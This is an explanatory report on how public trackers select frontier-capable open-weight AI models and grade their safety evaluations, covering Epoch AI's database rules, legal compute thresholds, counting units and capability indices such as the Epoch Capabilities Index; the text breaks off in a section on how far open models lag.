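# How Trackers Decide Which Open-Weight AI Models Are Frontier-Capable and How Well They Have Been Evaluated

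## What is being tracked, and why open weights need their own record

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, usually called weights, anyone can download and run. Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. After training, the weights hold nearly all that the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights are most of what that money produces.

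A tracker of open-weight models is a public register of these releases. Its maintainers must decide whether each model's abilities are close to those of the best existing models, and find out what is known about its capacity to help cause severe harm.

Most users of AI never handle weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Bengio and colleagues arrange the levels of access on a scale. Flamingo, a Google model that outsiders cannot use, is at the closed end. The public can reach Midjourney v7, an image generator, only through its own interface. Anthropic's Claude 4 accepts requests from other people's programs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 also lets customers fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. With Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's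 R1, users get the weights themselves. A developer that keeps the weights can watch for abuse, cut off an account, change a safeguard overnight or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls over people who hold their own copies.

A model can also move along the scale. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, describe how Z.ai released its GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A tracker's entry should start from the day of the download, since developers sometimes announce weights that do not arrive. (The model ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for weights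 promised and not shipped.)

People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes the best-known definition, requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It applies the same test to the phrase "open source weights". Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe. A licence can also disqualify a model. Meta's Llama licences restrict use, while an open-source licence has to allow use for any purpose.

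The missing data and code matter less for judging danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that access to the weights is what lets someone repurpose a model, and that licence terms do little to stop them. Its example is the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. So a tracker concerned with dangerous capabilities should ask only whether the public can download the weights. A fully open model, such as the one a Swiss public consortium released with its data and training code, then qualifies for the same reason as Llama.

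Nobody can take a release back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues count that as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person may have saved the file already or can find it elsewhere. Repairs run into the same trouble. A developer that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, whereas with downloaded weights it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. One consequence is convenient for record-keeping: the weights of a given release stay the same, so an evaluation from last year still refers to the same file. (What people can do with that file may have grown in the meantime, as tools and fine-tuned variants accumulate.)

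### What open release offers and what it risks

There is a good case for releasing weights. Tse and colleagues group the benefits under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a spread of power beyond a few companies and countries. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the parameters, which an API does not give. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises. Security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own machines when responding to an attack. Mozilla gives smaller, more specific examples of open AI in use. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone and works without a signal.

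Open weights also benefit trackers, because anyone with enough computing power can test a downloadable model without asking the developer. Evaluators of closed models depend on the developer for access, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they may feel pressure to soften or withhold findings to keep it.

The same access also helps people with bad intentions. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, but anyone who holds the weights can undo the training and leave out the filters, and the developer can't see what happens next. Safeguards can also be weakened by accident, sometimes by further training on harmless data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research institute's work on the subject, lists an October 2026 test that shows what a current open model can do. GLM-5.3 took security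 fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

It is less clear how many people could exploit this. The largest models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also note that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users only need to download it. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they cautioned against treating this as evidence of safety.

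Bengio and colleagues judge that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement but leave out the condition about capability. That condition matters here because trackers look for evidence of whether a given model is capable enough to be dangerous. This question is usually framed in terms of marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the harm that people could already do with existing models and other tools. Small additions can still add up over many releases.

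Timing is another reason open models need their own record. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare before similar cyber capabilities circulate without the safeguards. The window is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a general score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. A register of closed models would not show when that level of ability became downloadable, or whether anyone had tested the open model that provided it.

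### Benchmarks, dangerous-capability evaluations and refusal tests

A general capability benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of problems, for instance in mathematics or programming. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. These scores indicate how capable a model is overall, so they are the natural basis for deciding whether it belongs near the frontier.

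A dangerous-capability evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The tests recorded for GPT-5 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) include long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, troubleshooting of virology experiments, and questions on practical laboratory knowledge that textbooks leave out. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework, a classification that mathematics or programming scores could not have determined.

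A refusal test sends a model a batch of requests for help with something harmful and counts how many it declines. The result is useful for a model on a developer's servers, where the safeguards stay in place. It is a poor guide to the danger of an open-weight model, because someone who wants to misuse the model will remove the safeguards first. Harmful knowledge may remain in a model that refused every request, while a weak model may have little of it even if it refused none.

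Tse and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it after modification. Ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on that. They also cite evidence that the difference between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger, so refusal scores are most misleading for the models that a frontier tracker covers. A tracker should therefore not accept a refusal rate, however good, as a dangerous-capability evaluation.

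The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on an evaluation of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The evaluation placed the model only a few months behind the best closed models on capability but far behind them on safety. A single "quality" column could not record both findings. CSIS also treats misalignment, a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intend, as a separate property. A model can be dangerous without being misaligned if it faithfully does what a malicious user asks.

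### What "frontier" means

"Frontier" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes after reviewing several. The definitions measure different things and would put different models on a tracker's list.

According to Third Way, an American think tank, laws most often classify AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds: the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can know their figure before release, which makes the rule predictable. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules focused on pre-training, the first and once dominant stage,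 while later reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses when it answers have both become more important. Outsiders also struggle to work out training compute, because a model's weights show how many parameters it has but not how long its developer trained it.

Other definitions are based on general performance. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is at most twelve months behind the best on a wide range of general benchmarks. *Our mission*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, on conventional benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The rule is deliberately broad because the Forum uses it for membership and wants to include more than the current leaders. On the general scores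 that Raschka uses, it would admit both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, which was 177 days behind. A four-month limit would admit only Kimi.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that when a rule sets the bar in months behind the best model, the number of models that clear it depends on the pace of progress. If progress slows, last year's best model is nearly as good as this year's, so the bar is close to the top and few models clear it. If progress is fast, the bar is further from the top and more models clear it. They also concede a more serious weakness, which is that a model trained on particular kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one area and still score poorly in general.

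That weakness is why closeness to the best should be measured in the domain where the risk lies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) partly does this. It defines frontier AI by capability in general-purpose or specialised domains and sets no threshold for parameters or compute. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework of November 2026 applies the idea directly to open weights. In it, Tse and colleagues cover only a narrow subset of open-weight general-purpose models, "those whose capabilities in risk-relevant domains approach or match the current frontier". They argue that governance should concentrate on the releases with the largest consequences and leave the rest of the open ecosystem alone. They also call the definitions and governance mechanisms for open weights "still nascent" and find no consensus on how to manage the risks.

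This is probably the best statement of what a safety-minded tracker is after, but nobody could apply it as it stands. It does not say how near counts as approaching, or on which test. The framework later matches precautions to three kinds of release: those that exceed the closed frontier, those at parity with it and those well below it. A model three to six months behind, where the open leaders have lately been, fits none of them comfortably. (Z.ai also builds models that fall within the scope it helped to write, which is a reason for a tracker to set its own line.)

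Whether a model counts as frontier-capable can depend on whether the measure is general or domain-specific. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, on its general index, the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. If the limit were five months behind the frontier, a typical leading open model would qualify on general ability, but even the best would not qualify in cyber. Anyone who calls a model frontier-capable therefore needs to state the measure, the allowed gap and the date.

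### Who keeps records already

Several kinds of organisation publish relevant records, for different purposes. Research institutes such as Epoch AI want to know how far open models lag, how fast the gap is closing and how quickly frontier abilities become widely accessible. Index publishers such as Artificial Analysis rank models on a common scale. Raschka notes that the tests in its Intelligence Index change between versions, which suits comparison among new releases. To compare models over time, he used the company's separate Progress Index.

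Government institutes look at abilities relevant to security. AISI uses its own evaluations to report milestones in chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy, and it also tracks the gap between open and closed models.

Scorecard makers mostly grade companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' written safety policies in percentages, and gave one developer 16% for how it set its risk tolerance. Such a score measures the quality of a policy and can't be used to rate a model. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's indicator does examine the evaluations of particular models, but its purpose is to compare developers.

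This kind of tracker needs something from each of them: a list of releases, a measure of ability, results on dangerous capabilities, and a check of what developers have disclosed. There seems to be no published standard for combining these, so much of the procedure has to be justified by argument.

### The order of the work

Sheer numbers shape the procedure. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, and among the ten most downloaded some were about 400 times the size of others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved problem, made harder by the computing cost of testing what people could do with modified weights. Nobody can search for evidence on all of them with any care. A workable order is:

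1. List the candidates, with an existing database such as Epoch AI's as the starting point.
2. Apply a capability cut-off, fixed in advance and tied to a date.
3. Search for dangerous-capability evaluations of each model that passes, in the developer's documents and in the publications of outside testers.
4. Assign an evidence tier, from 0 (no evidence found) to 3 (independent evaluation), and mark as "unreviewed" any model for which the search has not yet taken place.
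5. Report the totals together with the rules and dates behind them.

A tracker applies the capability cut-off before searching for evaluations, partly to save work but also so that whether a model has been evaluated doesn't affect whether it is listed. If the tracker searched for evaluations first, it would find well-documented models more easily, and its totals would overstate how thoroughly frontier open models in general have been tested.

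This separation is easy to keep with a general capability index. It is harder with a cut-off in a single risk domain, because the results that would show a model to be near the frontier are often the same dangerous-capability results that the tracker then looks for. A model that nobody has tested in biology cannot meet a biology cut-off, so the register would leave it out because of the testing gap that the register should reveal.

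## Lists of models as the starting point

The easiest place to find candidates is Epoch AI's database of machine-learning models, which anyone can download as a spreadsheet. It held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and 3,731 by late November. Epoch built it to study trends in AI since the 1950s, so trackers that use it for another purpose need to understand its inclusion rules and labels.

### Epoch AI's rules

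Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for adding a model. Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must have a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine, qualifies without a paper of its own because other sources confirm its existence. Epoch excludes a theoretical work on neural-analog reinforcement because it reports no trained model.

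Any open-weight language model released today meets the last two conditions. The documentation condition matters more, because Epoch may miss a model whose developer uploads the weights with almost no description. Such a developer is also unlikely to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation, so these omissions would make open models look better tested than they are.

Epoch then marks some of the models as "notable". One of the following is enough:

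- More than 5,000 citations.
- A training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater.
- More than one million monthly active users.
- State-of-the-art performance, which means good reason to believe that the model was the best in existence for some task of genuine interest. The usual evidence is a result on a recognised benchmark.
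- An equivalent level of historical significance.
- The discretion of Epoch's staff, who might choose a model that is unusually cost-efficient at an important task without being the best at it.

Epoch AI gives two different citation thresholds for notable models. The database's main page still gives 1,000, as does an older manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, while the detailed documentation gives a higher figure. The higher figure is probably the current one, because the main page refers readers to the documentation for the criteria and is itself inconsistent, defining "notable" once with the cost rule and once without it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records no switch, though its last entry dates from July 2025. The difference hardly matters for a new open-weight model, since few papers collect even 1,000 citations within months.

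To qualify on cost, a model must meet a threshold of $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model ever trained, whichever is greater. The threshold therefore rises once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the columns of the spreadsheet, gives the example of Meta's Llama 2-70B from July 2023, which qualifies with an estimated training cost of $1.1 million. If the most expensive model cost $400 million, the threshold would be $4 million, and a new model with Llama 2-70B's budget would have to qualify another way. Outsiders can seldom check how Epoch applied this rule, because only 225 of the 3,731 records contain a cost estimate.

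### Why "notable" and "frontier" do not mean frontier-capable

Llama 2-70B also counts as notable for its citations, its users and its historical significance. These grounds don't expire, so the model remains notable long after better ones overtake it. A model can also be notable for a single narrow task. Epoch accepts GraphCast as state of the art in weather forecasting, but skill at forecasting has no bearing on whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

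A tracker can remove such models later, when it applies the capability cut-off, but it can't recover a model that never reached the list. For example, a small laboratory could spend $3 million training an open-weight model that trails the closed leaders by three months, isn't the best at anything and has hardly been cited yet. Nobody would know how many monthly users it had, because people who run the weights on their own machines don't report their use. This may be the kind of model the tracker is looking for, but Epoch would not count it as notable unless its staff used their discretion.

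In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ operations to train, Epoch's threshold for a "large-scale" model. Only 156 of them were notable, so a tracker that started with the notable models would have excluded more than half of the large-scale ones before assessing their capabilities.

Epoch's "frontier" label sounds closer to the purpose. On the main page, it means a model was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The guide to the columns says top five, as did an older copy of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. Epoch "clarified" the criterion in May 2025, so top ten is probably the current rule and the guide is out of date. In late November 2026, the label applied to 138 models.

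Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Epoch cites estimates that this algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, a year after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵. If ten larger training runs have taken place by then, the new model gets no frontier label, even though it is as capable as a model that has one.

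Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", can widen the gap between compute and ability. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability with much less compute. When a developer builds a new model on top of an existing one, Epoch includes the existing model's compute. But this rule as written seems to exclude a teacher's compute, because the teacher is not a component of the student. A distilled model could therefore be near the frontier in ability but rank far lower in compute.

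The label can also include weak models. A developer that does an enormous training run with poor data or an inefficient design may reach the top ten with a mediocre model. And because models are ranked as of their release date, even one that was strong at release keeps the label permanently. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, more directly measures what models can do.

### Missing figures and late entries

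Epoch has a figure for training compute for only 1,429 of its models, or 38%. Many developers do not publish one, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how staff try to fill the gap. When they know the size of a standard language model and of its training data, they can count the operations:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training examples × passes through the data

For text, the "examples" are tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Another method multiplies the chips' running time by their peak speed and by the share of that speed they probably reached. For Llama 2-70B this gives 7.7 × 10²³, close to the first estimate.

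They agree because Meta reported a lot about that model. When a developer reveals little, Epoch sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses it to estimate how much a model with the new scores would normally have needed. This overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient model, which may put that model on the list. But the figure really reflects capability, and Epoch warns against using such estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark results.

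The margins of error are also wide. Epoch labels its least certain estimates "speculative" and gives them a 90% range that extends by a factor of 31 in each direction. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁵, that range runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶.

Blank cells can cause a tracker to miss models. A filter that keeps only models above some level of compute drops every model with no compute figure, and Epoch's online explorer shows only models with estimates to plot. A tracker should work from the full spreadsheet and check the blanks by hand. This includes the column on access to the weights, which is empty for 850 models. Where it is filled in, it separates unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial open weights, and a tracker concerned with danger should include all three. The publication date may be when a model was announced rather than when its weights could be downloaded.

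Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018, and Epoch expects it to be worse in specialised fields such as audio generation. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, although on its main page it promises major models within two weeks. Less prominent ones can take months. Because the leading open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, a less prominent model could be near the frontier at release but fall behind before Epoch adds it. A tracker therefore has to follow developers' announcements itself.

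### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have set compute thresholds, and a tracker could list every open-weight model above one of them. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, says that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to have them, and the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. Compute is therefore a proxy for the legal test, and a list based on it alone would leave out any model the Commission had designated below the threshold.

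The figure remains in place despite considerable criticism. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update because the threshold reflected the technology of 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament. The amendments that took effect in July postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

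By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. At least one of them, Meta's Llama 3 405B, was open-weight. An Austrian regulator put it at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Neu*, a German trade article in Digital Magazin. Llama 3 405B will stay above the 10²⁵ threshold even as other models advance.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must also have had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety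 Act*. This revenue test is unsuitable for a tracker, because a small laboratory's weights are as easy to download as a large company's. The bill's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*, state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

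The New York act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This would have covered some of the models that a count of operations misses. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped the distillation clause and followed California's definition. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A tracker could not easily have used the distillation clause, since outsiders often don't know whose outputs a developer trained on.

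Another problem with fixed thresholds is that more and more models pass them. In May 2025, Epoch's median projection was about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. By then, passing the threshold would be little evidence that a model is near the frontier. This is tolerable for a candidate list because a later step removes the weak models, and a low threshold is safer than a high one. Epoch's large-scale threshold of 10²³ is a hundred times lower than the EU's and a thousand times lower than California's, so an efficient or distilled model is much more likely to pass it.

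### Selection by downloads

Trackers can also start with the most downloaded models on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Download counts are public, and using them doesn't require estimating training compute. Epoch's rule on monthly users also treats wide use as a reason to pay attention to a model.

Downloads measure popularity, which favors small models that run on an ordinary computer. Özcan and colleagues found huge differences in size among the ten most downloaded models, which suggests that download rankings sort models poorly by ability. The most capable open models need expensive hardware, so fewer people have a reason to download them, and a model released last week has had little time to accumulate downloads. A download also doesn't correspond to a user. An automated system may download the same files every day, while a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands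 of customers.

Download counts show roughly how widely a model has spread, and a tracker could usefully record them next to each entry. But they are a poor way to decide which models to list, because a capable group that means harm needs only one copy.

All this favours an inclusive list drawn from several sources. The tracker can start with Epoch's full table and keep models whose compute or access is unknown, along with every open-weight model flagged as "possibly over" 10²³. In late November, 521 models of all kinds had that flag. The tracker then adds open-weight models that appear in capability indices or developers' announcements but not yet in Epoch's table. A model needs only one source to be listed, and having few citations or users is no reason to remove it.

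Trackers can shorten the list further by release date. Suppose the cut-off admits models up to twelve months behind the best closed model. As long as open models trail closed ones, an open model released more than twelve months ago was already behind the best closed model at the time, so it is now more than twelve months behind. If the register covers only models that are frontier-capable today, trackers can leave that model out, allowing a margin of a few months in case an open model briefly took the lead. They have to keep older models if the register records whether each model was frontier-capable at release.

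### What counts as one model

The length of the list also depends on what the tracker treats as a single model. A family is a group of models that a developer releases under one name, often in several sizes. Each size may come in several checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at different points in training. Outsiders may also publish fine-tunes of any of these checkpoints.

Llama 2 shows how much this matters. Meta published it in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a pretrained model and as a version trained for chat. Suppose outsiders had also published forty fine-tunes, and an independent laboratory had tested only the 70-billion-parameter chat version for dangerous capabilities.

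| Unit of counting | Number of models | Share independently tested |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1 | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Size | 3 | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Developer's published weights | 6 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Published weights and outside fine-tunes | 46 | 1 of 46 (2%) |

The same test supports a claim that all of the models have been evaluated or that almost none have.

Epoch counts models in more than one way. For its database, it prefers the version of a family that used the most compute and adds others if they are notable in their own right. For its projections, it counts training runs instead, so it treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch therefore doesn't have to track a potentially large number of variants, though it concedes that some of them could be significant. A tracker of dangerous capabilities has to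 list V3 and R1 separately, because the extra training was meant to change what the model could do, and a test of V3 alone would not show whether it had.

Under EU guidelines, whether a modified model counts as new depends on who modified it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original developer's later changes are treated as part of the same model. An outsider becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which will happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3 405B, a third would be nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's whole threshold for systemic risk. The rule makes sense for assigning legal duties, but it can't be used to decide whether two sets of weights are equally dangerous, because the developer can improve a model greatly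 without creating a "new" one, and a fine-tune that uses little compute can undo its safeguards.

A better unit for a tracker is the developer's named release, represented by the most capable version that the public can download. Under this rule, Llama 2 is one entry, and V3 and R1 are separate entries. A smaller size gets its own entry only if its own scores pass the capability cut-off. If the developer publishes updated weights, the tracker adds a new entry with a new date and decides separately how far the old evidence still applies. Copies that someone has only compressed to run on cheaper hardware stay under the original entry.

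Third-party fine-tunes should normally appear as notes under the parent model, because they show what people can make from its weights. A fine-tune that clearly outscores its parent on the tracker's capability measure should have its own entry, since the parent's score no longer describes the best model people can download. Epoch's spreadsheet has a base-model column that helps trace fine-tunes to their parents, but it is filled in for only 709 models.

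## Capability indices and the choice of a cut-off

The tracker next needs one measure of ability that covers every model on the candidate list and the closed models it will compare them with. No single benchmark can do this. Nearly all of today's best models get full marks on tests that separated the best models two years ago, while weaker models score zero on the hardest current tests. Testers also choose different benchmarks for different models, so two models often have no test in common. A capability index avoids these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a good one to start with because Epoch has published its method, code and data.

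### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

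score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, as long as they are near its difficulty. Models far above or below it all score close to 100% or 0%.

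Turned round, the formula gives a model's capability from its score *p* on a benchmark whose difficulty and slope are known:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X has taken only benchmark A and scored 73%, while model Y has taken only benchmark B and scored 50%. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and A has a difficulty of 140, so X's capability is about 150. Y's capability can't be estimated yet because B's difficulty is unknown. But model Z has taken both tests, scoring 62% on A and 27% on B. Its score on A implies a capability of about 145, and its score on B then implies that B's difficulty is about 155. Y scored 50% on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty, about 155, which is five points above X's.

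Real data contain many models like Z, and their results never agree exactly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which would have done little to link the tests. The index has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models.

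The scale has no natural zero or unit. If Epoch added ten to every capability and every difficulty, the formula would predict the same scores. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to these two. A model at 155 is ahead of GPT-5 by a quarter of the distance between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch launched the index, it observed that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If that relationship still holds, a model eight points ahead of another can complete tasks about three times as long.

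One number can't describe every kind of ability. Ho and colleagues found that models' capability scores explained, on average, 71% of the variation in performance on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The prediction errors had a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores.

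There is also a possible conflict of interest. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the research, and two of its staff are co-authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent Epoch product, and anyone can check the calculation with the published code.

### Where the intervals come from

Epoch publishes a range with most scores and has changed how it calculates that range. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability up or down until the fit's overall error grew by 5%. This shows how tightly the data constrain a score, but it does not give a probability.

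For its 2026 studies of the gap between open and closed models, Epoch used the bootstrap. It drew a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the index. After hundreds of repetitions, the spread of a model's scores shows how much its position depends on which benchmarks it was tested on.

Epoch's current Bayesian method produces a probability distribution for each model's capability, and Epoch reports the mean and the 5th to 95th percentile range. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so that noisier benchmarks have less influence.

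Published intervals can overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. In the data from 1 September, it scored 151.0, with an interval from 149.4 to 152.6, less than a third as wide. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, but it had an interval of eleven points in the May data and none in the September data. The May intervals apparently included uncertainty about the position of the whole scale. An error in that position would shift all scores together, so it would hardly affect a comparison between two models. A tracker that copied the May intervals would have treated far too many models as borderline.

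The highest-scoring models tend to have less certain scores than the models behind them. In September, the interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model, was twice as wide as Kimi K2.6's. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the difficulty of these benchmarks is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method somewhat overestimates it. Any cut-off measured from the top score is also subject to this uncertainty.

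### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, so readers can recalculate it by hand without accepting a statistical model of ability. But the average is fair only if every model has been run on every benchmark, and it has no built-in way to adjust when the benchmarks change.

Replacing a test in an index can change which models meet a fixed cut-off, even if the models stay the same. In an invented example, an index gives equal weight to two tests. A closed model scores 94 and 56, for an average of 75, and an open model scores 90 and 40, for an average of 65. The publisher then replaces the first test, which has become too easy, with a harder one on which the models score 34 and 20. Their averages fall to 45 and 30, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15. Under a rule that admits any model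 within 10 points of the leader, the open model qualified before the change but no longer does.

The Intelligence Index changes in this way, as Raschka noted. A tracker can still use the index to compare current models, provided it records the version and takes all the scores from that version. It should never compare a new model's score with an older model's score from earlier rules.

Epoch, which had only 41 benchmarks in June 2026, also adds new ones. But it estimates each new test's difficulty and recalculates all models' scores on the same scale, so adding a hard test doesn't automatically lower them. Scores still shift a little, even for models with no new results.

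### How far open models lag

To choose a sensible cut-off, a tracker should know where the best open-weight models usually stand relative to the best closed ones. On a chart of the best open and best closed scores over time, the horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points.

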